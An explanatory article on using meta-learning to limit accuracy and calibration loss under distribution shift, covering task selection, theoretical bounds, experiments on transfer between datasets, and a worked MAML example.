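# Meta-learning for graceful degradation under distribution shift: fast adaptation, retraining and their costs

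## Distribution shift, graceful degradation and meta-learning

A machine-learning model learns from examples, called training data, and then makes predictions about new data. Ordinary training assumes that both come from the same distribution, with the same kinds of input in the same proportions and the same correct answers. Distribution shift is any difference between the training data and the data the model receives in use. Accuracy usually falls under such a shift, often without any visible sign. Graceful degradation means keeping that loss small and, above all, avoiding wrong answers given with high confidence. Meta-learning is one proposed way to do this. Developers train a model on many related problems so that it can adjust to a new one from a few examples.

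In *Graceful Degradation and Related Fields*, a survey centred on computer vision, Dymond (2021) argued for using meta-learning to achieve graceful degradation under distribution shift, with two reservations. According to *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers now adapt to many uses, still occasionally make unacceptable errors under distribution shift.

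### Three ways the data can change

The simplest distribution shift is a change in the inputs alone, called covariate shift because input features are also known as covariates. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model that is trained on daytime images and then used at night. The correct label for a pedestrian is the same, but the brightness and contrast of the images differ. Faults inside the system can also cause the shift, such as a blurred camera, a loose sensor mounting, or a software module that reads Fahrenheit as Celsius.

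In concept shift, the relation between input and correct answer changes. For example, a traffic-signal controller might take as input the number of vehicles in each lane. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) points out that once travel patterns have changed, the same count at one instant can lead to very different traffic over the next few minutes. If the counts themselves look ordinary, monitoring only the inputs won't detect the change, which is visible only in the outcomes.

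New classes can also appear. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier for dogs and cats that receives a picture of a fox. A standard classifier divides all its probability among the classes it has, so it will output "dog" or "cat", possibly with high confidence.

Papers name this last case inconsistently, so it is safer to check each paper's definition than to rely on the term. Tamang and colleagues count new classes as concept or semantic shift, while *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses "semantic shift" only for unseen classes. In *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, "label shift" means a change in how common each label is while the members of each class look the same as before, as when flu becomes more common in winter.

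### Graceful degradation

The term "graceful degradation" comes from fault-tolerant computing. Herlihy and Wing (1991), in *Specifying graceful degradation*, proposed a way to specify in advance what a program may do when conditions deteriorate. The program meets its preferred specification while the environment satisfies a full set of constraints. When only a weaker set holds, a weaker specification applies, which permits behaviour that is "undesired but tolerated". For example, a queue that normally releases its oldest item might release the oldest unlocked item when another process has locked the oldest one. Zhou, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2007), in *Graceful degradation via versions*, explained that even a fault-tolerant system needs a similar provision because its guarantees rest on an assumed failure model, typically a limit on how many parts fail at once, and that assumption sometimes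 fails.

Dymond applied the idea of graceful degradation to machine learning, with unfamiliar data in place of broken parts. He defines it as minimizing the drop in performance as the data move further from the training distribution. He cares less about the errors themselves than about how they occur, because models tend to be over-confident where they have little relevant training data.

The 1991 method had an explicit lesser specification, but the output of a neural network far from its training data is whatever its architecture happens to produce. *TrustMix* (Ziomek, Osborne and Teh, 2026) supplies such a specification by mixing the model's prediction with a fallback that the user chooses. It measures how far an input lies from the training data in the model's internal representation and converts that distance into a trust weight between zero and one, so that the fallback counts for more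 as the distance grows. For numerical predictions, the default fallback is the average and spread of the model's own outputs on its training data.

On a task of predicting a number from face photographs, this cut the median negative log-likelihood from 8.36 to 1.57 on corrupted images and from 0.39 to 0.34 on clean ones. Negative log-likelihood is higher when a model gave lower probability to the true answer. The improvement comes from giving more cautious answers, not from the original model learning anything about corrupted photographs.

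### How to measure it

The obvious way to measure graceful degradation is to plot accuracy against the size of the shift. *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* (2026) reports such a test of a ResNet-18, a small image classifier, on pet photographs with increasing levels of noise and blur. Accuracy was 87.6% on clean images, 34.7% at the highest noise level and 25.9% at the highest blur level. Accuracy between these extremes also matters, because a deployed system probably encounters mild shifts more often than severe ones.

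Real changes, unlike artificial corruption, don't come with a severity scale. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) looks for a theoretical bound on the error in new conditions, based on the error in the old ones plus a measure of the shift. In practice, engineers use stand-ins such as the distance in *TrustMix*. Ziomek and colleagues found that the underlying model made worse predictions on inputs at a greater distance in all nine settings tested, but the average rank correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.49, so in some settings distance is only weakly related to prediction quality.

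Accuracy also leaves out confidence. A classifier turns its final scores into probabilities, and users commonly read the largest one as the model's confidence. Dymond lists three measures of how far that number misleads:

- E99 is the error rate among predictions made with 99% certainty.
- Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and actual accuracy, taken over bands of confidence.
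- The Brier score penalises a model for putting too little probability on the right label.

Calibration error can change a lot under distribution shift. In the *TrustMix* experiments, a standard network for the 100-class CIFAR-100 image set had a calibration error of about 6 percentage points on ordinary images and 29 on the most heavily corrupted ones. A correction that helps on familiar data may also make calibration worse on shifted data. Temperature scaling, a common correction that fits a single number on held-out familiar examples, reduced the calibration error of an ImageNet vision transformer from 5.8 points to 3.4 on clean images. On heavily corrupted images it raised the error from 2.8 points to 10.1, which a test on clean images alone would have missed. Dymond complains that research on meta-learning and domain adaptation mostly reports accuracy and neglects the confidence of wrong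 answers, so the measure he cares about most is often missing.

Recovery time also matters for a system that updates itself, but his survey includes no measure of it. A workable one is the time from the start of the shift until accuracy returns to an agreed level, including the time to notice the problem, obtain labels, run the update and check it. Suppose a system sorts 1,000 images a day at 95% accuracy. If a shift cuts accuracy to 60% and an update restores it after one day, the system makes 350 extra errors. If accuracy drops only to 80% but stays there for 30 days, it makes 4,500 extra errors, despite the smaller drop.

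### Passive and active responses

Dymond sorts the possible responses by whether the model changes after deployment. In a passive response, the model stays the same. It can report its uncertainty and let a person take over. In his example of a drone surveying a coast after a tsunami, the operator catalogues the doubtful area by hand. The model can also give a coarser answer, such as "bird" when it is too uncertain to answer "pigeon". In zero-shot classification, which Dymond also counts as passive, the model recognises a class from a description without having had any examples of it.

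Epistemic uncertainty, which comes from training data that do not cover the case at hand, matters most under distribution shift, and uncertainty reports help only if they reflect it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the data themselves, as with a blurred digit that could be a 1 or a 7.

Active responses update the model, and Dymond orders them by how much has to change. In active learning, the system selects inputs for an operator to label and learns from them. Dymond discusses this together with continual learning, where new data arrive in a stream. Domain adaptation suits a model whose task stays the same while its surroundings change, such as the drone over a new landscape, and it often has only unlabelled data from the new place. He reserves meta-learning for a change in the task, when the model has to recognise things it had no class for.

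That placement is narrower than the field's usage. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, let the problems in one family differ in their objective, their starting conditions or the way events unfold, so the same job under new conditions can count as a new problem. They are stricter than Dymond about the form of the inputs. By convention, all problems in a family share one format, such as all colour images or all greyscale, whereas Dymond writes of the feature space itself changing.

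Passive systems need less maintenance, but they lose full function in unfamiliar conditions. Active systems can keep working, but they need continual updates, and each update complicates the verification of software already in service. The choice also depends on what the designers could foresee. Known unknowns are kinds of unfamiliar data that the designers anticipated and could prepare for, while unknown unknowns are kinds that nobody anticipated. A drone team that expects to work in snow can collect pictures of snow, but not of a hazard that nobody has thought of. Dymond thinks that reporting uncertainty still works for unknown unknowns, that giving coarser answers often does, and that active learning does if the operator can label the strange object. He limits domain adaptation and meta-learning to known unknowns.

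### The vocabulary of meta-learning

The basic unit of meta-learning is the task, a learning problem with its own data. Hoppmann and Scholz use a collection of animal photographs with only ten pictures per species, too few to train an ordinary network properly. But telling cats from horses requires much the same skills as telling cats from dogs, such as finding the animal, following its outline, and comparing noses and ears. Each comparison is a task, and the training tasks come from a population called the task distribution.

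In each task, the model adapts to a few examples, called the support set, and its developers then score it on separate examples, called the query set. An n-way k-shot test has n classes and k labelled examples of each. In a 2-way 1-shot test, for example, the model gets one labelled photograph of a cat and one of a horse, then has to classify new photographs of both. Random guessing would average 50% accuracy in this test and 20% in a 5-way test, so accuracies from tests with different numbers of classes are not comparable.

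Meta-training runs in two loops. The inner loop adapts the model to one task using the support set. The outer loop uses the adapted models' errors on their query sets, across many tasks, to adjust the shared starting point so that the next adaptations go better. How it does this depends on the training algorithm. Because the outer loop optimises performance after adaptation, a meta-trained model may be mediocre before it has seen any examples of the new task.

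Testing then uses tasks that played no part in training. Dymond describes an experiment on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten alphabets, in which researchers tested a model on alphabets they had kept out of meta-training. The model learned part of each new alphabet and then had to recognise the rest of the examples. Such test tasks differ from the training tasks only in the way the training tasks differ from each other, such as by using another alphabet or another pair of animals. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model can adapt to changes of an expected kind, but much weaker evidence about how a deployed system will handle conditions outside the task distribution.

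### Three routes and two disputed limits

With meta-learned fast adaptation, most of the work comes before deployment. The drone's developers would meta-train on many past disasters, treating each one as a task, and the crew would label a few photographs on arrival at a new site.

Few-shot retraining is more direct: the operator already has a small labelled set from the new conditions and continues training the deployed model on it. Dymond discusses this under meta-learning because an operator who expects a change of environment may have such data ready. But a model without meta-training can be retrained in the same way, so meta-learning has to do better than plain retraining on the same examples.

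Unsupervised meta-learning keeps the two loops but builds its training tasks from unlabelled data, for instance by treating each group of similar aerial photographs as a class. This removes the need for labelling before deployment, but the crew will usually still need a few labels at the new site.

Dymond ends his discussion of meta-learning by arguing that the methods require known unknowns and large amounts of data. He says unsupervised versions reduce the need for labels but "cannot remove the requirement for large amounts of data". His survey summarises other groups' results without new experiments, so both limits are claims that still need testing.

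The first has a strong and a weak reading. The strong reading requires designers to foresee the exact condition the model will meet, while the weak one requires only that the new condition resemble the training tasks closely enough for the shared starting point to help. The strong reading is hard to reconcile with Dymond's own view of active learning. If an operator can label an unforeseen object and an ordinary model can learn from those labels, a meta-trained model could use the same labels as its support set. It would take experiments to find out whether meta-training would still help at that point or would leave the model worse off than ordinary training.

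The second limit does not specify whether many tasks, many examples per task or many labels are needed, and these cost different amounts. It also matters who pays for the data. Hoppmann and Scholz observe that large pretrained models increasingly show abilities that researchers once had to build in through special training schemes. A team that starts from such a model may be able to adapt quickly using data that another organisation collected, so it could spend little on data itself even if Dymond is right about the total.

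## Choosing and gathering the training tasks

A team that plans to meta-train a model must first choose its training tasks. A sensible start is to list the changes the team expects after deployment and where examples of each could come from. Dymond describes a city that analyses its own camera and traffic data. Traffic grows around public holidays, and crowds gather in certain areas around football matches. If the city has kept its recordings, each past holiday or match can serve as one task. The table adds two more changes to his example.

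| Expected change | Possible training tasks | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic around public holidays | One task for each past holiday | A holiday during a long bridge closure, if that has never happened |
| Crowds on match days | One task for each past match | Matches at a new stadium in another district |
| A new type of camera | One task for each camera model in use, plus images with altered colour and sharpness | Faults that no camera has had so far |
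| New kinds of vehicle | Tasks that each use a different subset of the known vehicle classes | A vehicle that looks like none of them |

The team will have no data for some of the changes on such a list. A 5-way 5-shot task with 15 query images per class needs 100 labelled images, and a city that will install new cameras next year may not have any images from them. The change is a known unknown in Dymond's sense, but the team can't build a task for it without a substitute, such as images from another camera. The benefit of having foreseen the change then depends on how good the substitute is.

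### What an average over tasks guarantees

Meta-training looks for shared parameters that give a low error after adaptation, averaged over tasks. Galan-Cuenca, Saval-Calvo and Gallego (2026), in *Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?*, use this average to compare ways of training:

$$R(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{T\sim p}\left[\frac{1}{|Q_T|}\sum_{(x,y)\in Q_T}\ell\bigl(h_{\theta,T}(x),\,y\bigr)\right]$$

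Here θ denotes the shared parameters and T a task from the task distribution p. The model h uses the support set of T to predict a label for each query example x, and the loss ℓ measures how badly the prediction matches the correct label y. Dividing the sum by |Q_T|, the number of query examples, gives the average loss on one task, and 𝔼 is the average over all tasks. The formula assumes that all tasks come from a single task distribution, as *Domain generalization through meta-learning* (Gholamzadeh Khoee, Yu and Feldt, 2024) states.

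Each kind of task counts in proportion to its probability under p. Suppose that 1% of a drone's training tasks involve snow and that the average error is 1%. The model could be wrong about every snow image and right about everything else. If 20% of real missions involve snow, that model's average error in use will be 20%. More generally, if no kind of task is more than B times as common in use as in training, the average error in use is at most B times the average error in training, provided that the tasks within each kind stay the same. B is 20 in this example, and would have been 2 if the developers had raised the share of snow tasks in training to 10%.

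If the training tasks include no snow, no value of B is large enough. Two models with the same training error can then differ completely on snow, and the training loss can't be used to tell which is better. This is the formal version of Dymond's claim that meta-learning needs known unknowns. The requirement is milder than it sounds, because the designers have to give each kind of task some share of the training distribution but don't have to predict how often it will occur or which instance of it the model will meet. Even without a guarantee, a drone model that has learned to adapt to sand and volcanic ash might cope with snow, though the developers would have to test it to find out.

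Even within the task distribution, a learner with a low average error can do very badly on some tasks. Baxter (2011) uses Markov's inequality in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* to show that the share of tasks with an error of at least γ can't exceed the average error divided by γ. With an average error of 5%, as many as 10% of tasks could have an error of 50%. A team that cares about graceful degradation should therefore check the error on its worst tasks as well as the average error.

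### How many tasks, and how many examples of each

Nobody can compute the average over all possible tasks, so the team uses n tasks with m examples each and hopes that what works for those will work for the next task. Baxter's theory (2000) gives values of n and m large enough to justify this hope, assuming that training and future tasks are drawn independently from the same distribution.

His running example is handwriting, where telling "A" from all other characters is one task and telling "B" from the rest is another. Removing small rotations from the image helps with all of these tasks. In the neural network version of the theory, the learner uses all the training tasks together to find shared features of this kind, then fits only a simple final layer for each task.

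Let W be the number of adjustable weights in the feature network and k the number of features it produces. For a fixed accuracy and confidence, Baxter's bounds grow as follows:

$$n \propto W, \qquad m \propto k+\frac{W}{n}$$

The term W/n is each task's share of the data needed to learn the shared features. If k is 50 and W is 100,000, then k + W/n is 10,050 with 10 tasks, 150 with 1,000 tasks and 51 with 100,000 tasks. The bounds contain unspecified constants, so these figures show relative amounts of data, not numbers of images. A new task needs only about k examples in the same units, because the features have already been learned. Meta-learning therefore reduces the data needed at the new site but requires a great deal of data beforehand.

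Extra examples of each task can't make up for having too few tasks. With ten tasks and a million examples of each, the learner would learn those ten almost perfectly but would still have only ten samples of what a task can be like, so features that suit all ten might do so by coincidence.

The same problem affects the measurement of a finished model. Suppose that its accuracy varies between sites with a standard deviation of σ₁, and that its results on single images within a site vary with a standard deviation of σ₂. The variance of its average accuracy over n sites with m images each is

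$$\frac{\sigma_1^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_2^2}{nm}$$

Collecting more images per site reduces only the sampling error within each site. If accuracy varies between sites with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an average over four sites has a standard error of at least 5 points, however many images come from each one. With 100 sites, the minimum is 1 point.

Datasets for this kind of research can cover few styles, even if they contain many images. Gholamzadeh Khoee and colleagues describe PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. A typical experiment trains a model on three of these styles and tests it on the fourth, so the model learns from only three examples of a style, however many images each contains. They also identify a lack of diverse tasks as one of the main obstacles to using meta-learning on unseen kinds of data, and add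 that the methods often need many tasks, which may not be available.

How many training tasks are enough is harder to determine. Baxter's general theorem gives explicit constants, but they are too pessimistic for planning. For 95% confidence that the true average error is no more than 10 points above the error on the training tasks, the theorem requires about 130,000 tasks, even when there is only one possible set of features and so nothing to choose. That number is sufficient, but far fewer may be enough. Baxter mentions an experiment in which researchers used 400 Japanese characters to learn a measure of distance between images, then successfully used that measure to learn 2,600 other characters.

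A learning curve is more practical. The team meta-trains three models, on a quarter, half and all of its tasks, and scores them on the same held-out tasks. If the error is still falling between half and all of the tasks, more tasks would probably help. If it has levelled off, the network itself may be the limit, since more tasks won't help a network that can't represent features suited to them.

### Memorising the training tasks

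A model can also reach a low training error without learning to adapt. Suppose every task for the disaster drone is to label photographs as flooded or dry, and one fixed classifier can do this at all the training sites. The support set then adds no information, so the outer loop may learn that fixed classifier. At a new site where floodwater looks different, the crew's labelled photographs may hardly change the model's predictions.

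This can happen even when the sites need different rules. If each site has a recognisable skyline, the network can identify the site from the query image and apply the rule it stored for that site. Collecting more photographs at the same sites makes this shortcut more accurate, while adding new sites makes it harder to use, because the network has to store more rules and each is useful less often.

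Standard few-shot image tests largely avoid the problem by renumbering the classes in every task. Class 1 may be a cat in one task and a horse in the next, so the model has to use the support set to tell which is which. In many practical tasks, the labels have fixed meanings, as "flooded" does at every site. Developers could swap the two labels at random during meta-training, but the model would then lose the benefit of knowing in advance what a flood usually looks like.

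Memorisation is easier to test for than to rule out. The developers adapt the model to held-out tasks with the correct support labels, repeat the adaptation with the labels shuffled, and compare accuracy on the query sets. If shuffling makes little difference, the model isn't learning from the support labels. The test is most informative on tasks where the unadapted model does badly, because adaptation has room to improve accuracy on them.

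### In-domain and out-of-domain training tasks

The usual few-shot tests satisfy the theory's assumption by taking training and test classes from the same dataset, as in the Omniglot experiment with handwritten alphabets. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues call this in-domain pre-training and argue that it is unrealistic, because people with only five labelled images of something rarely have thousands of labelled images of something closely related.

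To measure how much it matters, they used eight image datasets: five of handwriting and other symbols, including music notation and Egyptian hieroglyphs, two of everyday photographs and one of medical scans. Each dataset took a turn as the target. The networks learned to classify the target images in one of three ways:

- from the support set alone, with no pre-training
- after training on other classes from the same dataset
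- after training on one of the other seven datasets

The training and test classes did not overlap. Tests had 5 or 20 classes with 1, 5 or 10 labelled examples of each, and pre-training used 4,000 tasks.

Matching Networks classify an image by comparing it with the individual support examples, Prototypical Networks compare it with the average of each class, and Relation Networks learn how to make the comparison.

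In-domain pre-training raised accuracy by 33.41 percentage points on average over no pre-training. Out-of-domain pre-training with labelled data raised it by 23.75 points. A standard test would overstate the benefit by roughly the difference, 9.66 points, for a team with no related data of its own.

Still, training on tasks from a different domain gave about 71% of the gain from in-domain training. This counts against the strong reading of Dymond's first limit, that designers must foresee the exact condition. The result fits the weak reading much better, that new conditions only have to resemble the training tasks closely enough. In the 20-way 5-shot test on Omniglot, accuracy ranged from 45.5% to 72.6% depending on which other dataset the network had trained on. Training on Omniglot itself gave 61.7%, which was lower than the result from the best outside dataset.

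Out-of-domain training can also do harm. In the 20-way tests, it gave lower accuracy on both sets of everyday photographs than no pre-training. The average gain over all targets was 10 points in the 20-way tests and 23.64 in the 5-way tests. The overall figure of 23.75 is higher than both, so these averages can't all cover the same runs. The out-of-domain gain is 20.35 points in an appendix that averages over every pair of source and target. The ranking of the methods is therefore more reliable than the exact size of the gap.

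A few labelled target images can make up for part of the mismatch. When Galan-Cuenca and colleagues continued training on the support set, accuracy rose by a further 7.69 points on average after out-of-domain pre-training, but by only 1.37 after in-domain pre-training. With a single example per class, the extra training lowered the accuracy of the in-domain networks by 0.45 points, perhaps because they overfitted to so few images.

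All these comparisons use a weak baseline, a network without pre-training that learns only from the support set, which can be as small as five images. The gains therefore show that earlier training on other data helps, but they don't show that organising this training as few-shot tasks is better than training an ordinary classifier on the same data.

The experiments also show that a count of tasks can be misleading. The music notation set has 28 classes of symbol, of which about 22 were available for training. Those 22 make 26,334 different 5-way tasks, but the tasks all reuse the same symbols from the same collection, so they are far from independent draws in Baxter's sense. For a team that wants to read another kind of notation, they amount to closer to one example than to 26,334.

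### Choosing a source dataset

A team without in-domain data has to pick an outside source. In the Alicante experiments, the best source beat the worst by 11.2 points on average. Training on every candidate would find the best one but take a lot of computation, so Galan-Cuenca and colleagues looked for a score that a team could use to choose a source before training.

For each source-target pair, they calculated a set of measures. Some were simple, such as the difference in brightness or number of classes, or whether both datasets belonged to the same broad category. Others measured how much the two sets of images overlapped in a network's internal representation. Another used an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and rebuilds them. They trained it on the target images and checked how well it rebuilt the source images.

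None of these measures predicted the accuracy gain well alone, and the strongest had a correlation of 0.365 with it. The researchers then applied factor analysis, which condenses many related measures into a few factors, and one factor reached a correlation of 0.748. When they chose the source with the highest score on this factor, the median loss compared with the best available source was only 1.37 points.

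That figure is probably optimistic. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues selected the factor because it matched the gains they had already measured, and they describe no test on a target left out of the fitting. Another team would also need results from many training runs to fit such a factor. A much simpler rule did almost as well: choosing a source from the same broad category as the target, such as handwriting for handwriting, gave a median loss of 2.41 points, although the losses varied more from target to target. This rule is a reasonable starting point for most teams.

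The score also requires a few labelled images of the target, because several of its most influential measures come from a network that has learned from the target's support set. A team could use the score for a site it is about to enter, but not for conditions that nobody has photographed.

The sizes of all these effects could also be quite different with detailed photographs or large pretrained models. The researchers rescaled every image to 40 by 40 pixels so that one network could handle all eight datasets, and they tested only networks that classify by comparison.

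### Checking that the tasks are related

Within one domain, the training tasks should differ enough to make adaptation worthwhile but still share features. In *Meta-Learning to Address Data Shift in Time Series Classification*, Myren, Parikh and Klein (2026) tested for both conditions with a benchmark of earthquake signals they built at Los Alamos National Laboratory.

Each task in the SeisTask benchmark is to decide whether a five-second recording of ground motion contains an earthquake signal or only noise. The signals come from a simulator with five settings: the number of underground layers, the number of round bodies embedded in them, the speed of the waves, and the frequency and shape of the initial pulse. Each setting has three levels, and each of the 3⁵ = 243 combinations is a task. A task contains 420 recordings, half with a signal and half without. To make the problem realistic,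 the researchers added real noise from Italian recordings to the simulated signals, at five times the signal's power.

They then trained a separate model for each task and tested it on all the others. For each task, they calculated the share of the 242 outside models that did worse than the task's own model. (The paper's text describes the opposite share, but its equation and interpretation fit this one.) If all the tasks were alike, a task's own model would have no advantage, and the shares would be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the tasks had nothing in common, the shares would all be close to 1. The actual shares were concentrated near 1 with some spread, and the researchers concluded that the tasks differed but shared useful features.

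This test detects differences between tasks better than it detects common features. A task's own model could beat all 242 outside models even if every one of them had 90% accuracy, and the tasks would then have a lot in common. A team that uses the test should also check how far the outside models' accuracy is above chance, which is 50% here.

Myren and colleagues also examined accuracy across tasks. They measured how similar two tasks were by feeding the same recordings to a model trained on each and comparing the models' internal activations. Models transferred better between tasks that were similar by this measure. The researchers used the measure to sort the tasks into a tree and set aside one branch of 102 tasks for testing. Models trained on the remaining 141 tasks were markedly less accurate on that branch.

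Under a random split, many test tasks would have differed from a training task in only one setting, which would have inflated the result. Other teams can copy the method by holding out whole regions, seasons or types of equipment instead of random tasks.

Myren and colleagues also used the benchmark to test the common advice to make training tasks as diverse as possible, by comparing two ways of drawing tasks during meta-training. Uniform sampling gave every task the same chance, while diverse sampling gave the branches of the tree equal weight, so that a task with many close relatives came up less often. They evaluated both methods on the 102 held-out tasks and on a second set of 35 tasks made from real earthquake recordings.

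Diverse sampling lowered accuracy on the simulated test tasks, where it made the training mix less similar to the test tasks, and raised accuracy on the real recordings, where it made the mix more similar. Myren and colleagues concluded that similarity to the test tasks mattered more than diversity alone. The evidence is thin because it covers two sampling methods and two test sets, and similarity changed together with diversity in both. An experiment that varied one and held the other fixed would be more convincing.

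This conclusion agrees with the earlier arithmetic about snow. A team that knows which conditions are coming should give them a large share of the training tasks. If it doesn't know, it can divide the training equally among K kinds of task, so that no kind can be more than K times as common in use as in training. This limits the damage from a wrong forecast, but probably lowers accuracy somewhat in the conditions that turn out to be most common.

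The benchmark gives only partial guidance on the number of tasks needed. Its largest network, with 274,017 parameters, adapted to held-out tasks after training on at most 141 tasks, far fewer than Baxter's bounds would require. Myren and colleagues varied the training data from 10 to 100 examples per class in each task, but not the number of tasks, and they acknowledge that the results might differ with more or fewer tasks.

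### Simulated and altered data

Simulation gives exact labels, and each new combination of settings is another task. Adding a sixth setting with three levels to the earthquake simulator would raise the number of tasks from 243 to 729, but the extra tasks would still share everything the simulator holds fixed. It models a two-dimensional slice of ground about three kilometres across, in which one type of wave always travels at half the speed of the other. The background noise has the same distribution in every task, so a model isn't trained to adapt to a station with unusual noise, and more combinations of the existing settings won't change that.

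On the real recordings, networks trained on the simulated tasks quickly reached good accuracy but then improved much more slowly than they had on the simulated test tasks. By the similarity measure, the real and simulated tasks were moderately alike, but Myren and colleagues suspect that the true shift was larger than this suggested. A reassuring similarity score is therefore not enough to show that a simulator is good enough. Before generating thousands of tasks, a team can go through its list of expected changes and mark those the simulator has no setting for.

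Altering real data takes even less work. In one of their methods, Galan-Cuenca and colleagues treated each unlabelled image as its own class and used altered copies of it as the support set. This worked nearly as well as using labelled source data. They cropped the images slightly, rotated them by up to 5 degrees, changed the colours, and added blur and noise. They didn't mirror the images, because orientation can carry meaning in music, medical scans and writing, where a mirrored "b" becomes a "d".

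All alterations of this kind rely on the correct label staying the same. They can therefore imitate many covariate shifts, such as darker or blurrier images, but not concept shift, where the correct label for the same input changes. They also can't supply missing content, so rotating or recolouring a photograph of an intact bridge won't produce one of a collapsed bridge.

A simulator can represent both changes, but only after someone has thought of and modelled them. Simulated and altered tasks can help with an unforeseen condition only if it happens to resemble something in the training mix.

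The final test should therefore use real tasks that weren't used to design the simulator or choose the alterations. It doesn't need to be large. If accuracy varies between sites by 10 points, as in the earlier example, an average over 12 real sites with many images each has a standard error of about 3 points, which is small enough to detect a 15-point drop between simulated and real conditions.

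## Training a model to adapt from a few labelled examples

Once a team has its tasks, it needs an algorithm that uses them to find a good starting point. The best-known one is model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) proposed in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*. It works with any model that learns by gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network. Each step calculates how a small change to each parameter would affect the loss, then adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it. MAML adapts with the same kind of step, so it needs no special network and adds no parameters.

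### How MAML works

For the disaster drone, one round of meta-training goes like this:

1. Draw a few past disasters from the training tasks and copy the model's current parameters once for each.
2. Adapt each copy with one or a few gradient steps on the support set of its disaster.
3. Score each adapted copy on the query set of the same disaster.
4. Return to the original parameters and move them in the direction that would have lowered the query losses of the adapted copies. Then discard the copies.

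The second step is the inner loop. With a single gradient step, the adapted parameters for task i are

$$\theta_i'=\theta-\alpha\,\nabla_\theta L_{S_i}(\theta)$$

where θ is the shared starting point, L with subscript Sᵢ is the loss on the support set, and α is the inner step size. The fourth step is the outer loop, with its own step size β and the losses on the query sets Qᵢ:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\beta\,\nabla_\theta\sum_i L_{Q_i}(\theta_i')$$

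The outer update measures the loss at the adapted parameters θᵢ′ but changes the starting point θ. It therefore needs to know how a small change in θ would have affected θᵢ′. Since the formula for θᵢ′ already contains a gradient, differentiating it produces a second derivative:

$$\nabla_\theta L_{Q_i}(\theta_i')=\bigl(I-\alpha\,\nabla^2 L_{S_i}(\theta)\bigr)\,\nabla L_{Q_i}(\theta_i')$$

The last factor is the ordinary gradient at the adapted parameters. The bracket corrects this gradient to account for how the inner step depends on the starting point. An inner loop with several steps has one such bracket per step. Computing the brackets takes extra time and memory, which is why there are variants that need less of both.

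Finn and colleagues first tested MAML on sine waves. Each task was a wave with its own amplitude and phase, and the network had to predict the whole curve from a few points. Joint training, which fits one set of parameters to all the tasks, prepares the network poorly for this because the correct output for the same input differs between tasks. Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018) point out in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* that the waves average to zero everywhere if their phases cover a full cycle. The best single prediction is then a flat line.

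After one gradient step on five points, the jointly trained network had a mean squared error of 2.41, compared with 0.67 for the meta-trained network. After ten steps, the errors were 2.19 and 0.35. When all the points lay in one half of the range, the meta-trained network still predicted the other half well, so it had learned something about the shape the waves share.

### A worked example with two tasks

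A model with a single parameter θ is enough to show what MAML does differently. Suppose it has two training tasks with these losses:

$$L_1(\theta)=\tfrac12\,(\theta-0)^2,\qquad L_2(\theta)=\tfrac12\cdot 3\,(\theta-4)^2$$

The best value is 0 for the first task and 4 for the second, whose loss curve is three times as steep. The inner step size is 0.25, and the support and query sets are large enough to give the same loss.

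Joint training minimises the sum of the two losses. The gradient of the sum is θ + 3(θ − 4), which is zero at θ = 3.

MAML minimises the sum after one inner step. In the first task, the step takes θ to 0.75θ, so three quarters of the distance to the optimum remains. In the second, the steeper slope produces a larger step, and only a quarter of the distance remains. The summed loss after adaptation is

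$$\tfrac12\,(0.75\,\theta)^2+\tfrac32\,\bigl(0.25\,(\theta-4)\bigr)^2$$

and its minimum is at θ = 1. MAML starts closer to the first task because adaptation is slow there, and relies on the inner step to cover the longer distance to the second.

Before adaptation, the summed loss is 6 for the ordinary model (θ = 3) and 14 for the meta-trained model (θ = 1). After one adaptation step, it is 2.625 for the ordinary model and 1.125 for the meta-trained one. The meta-trained model is therefore better only after it adapts, so a drone crew waiting for its first labels would do better to run an ordinary model until they arrive.

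Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2020), in *How Does the Task Landscape Affect MAML Performance?*, proved a more general version of this result for linear regression. They call a task hard if gradient descent approaches its optimum slowly, as in the first task above. MAML settles near the optima of the hard tasks, while joint training favours the easy ones. If the two tasks in the example were equally steep, both methods would choose θ = 2, and meta-training would have no advantage over joint training.

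A difference in hardness isn't sufficient, however. The optima of the hard tasks must also lie close together and far from those of the easy tasks, because a single starting point can't be near hard tasks that are scattered in all directions. When the hardness gap is large enough relative to the noise in the inner step, the ratio of the two methods' excess losses after adaptation is roughly

$$\frac{\text{excess loss from the joint start}}{\text{excess loss from the MAML start}}\approx 1+\frac{R^2}{r_H}$$

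Excess loss is the loss above the best achievable on each task, R is the scaled distance between the centres of the easy and hard optima, and r_H is the spread of the hard optima. If R² is twice r_H, the joint start leaves about three times as much excess loss as MAML's. For the drone, MAML would be most useful if the slow-to-learn conditions, perhaps smoke and darkness, needed parameters that were close to each other but far from those for clear daylight.

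Now add a task that nobody foresaw, with loss ½(θ − c)². After one step of 0.25, the losses are:

| Optimum of the unforeseen task | Adapted loss from θ = 3 (joint training) | Adapted loss from θ = 1 (MAML) |
|---|---|---|
| c = 20 | 81.3 | 101.5 |
| c = −20 | 148.8 | 124.0 |

The joint start gives the lower loss when c is above 2, and the MAML start does when c is below 2. Neither training method had any information about c, so which start is better depends on where the new task happens to lie. Both results are also much worse than those on the training tasks. After ten steps on exact data, the losses at c = 20 would fall to 0.46 and 0.57, so for a distant task the amount of adaptation matters much more than the starting point. But a crew can take that many steps safely only if it has enough good labels.

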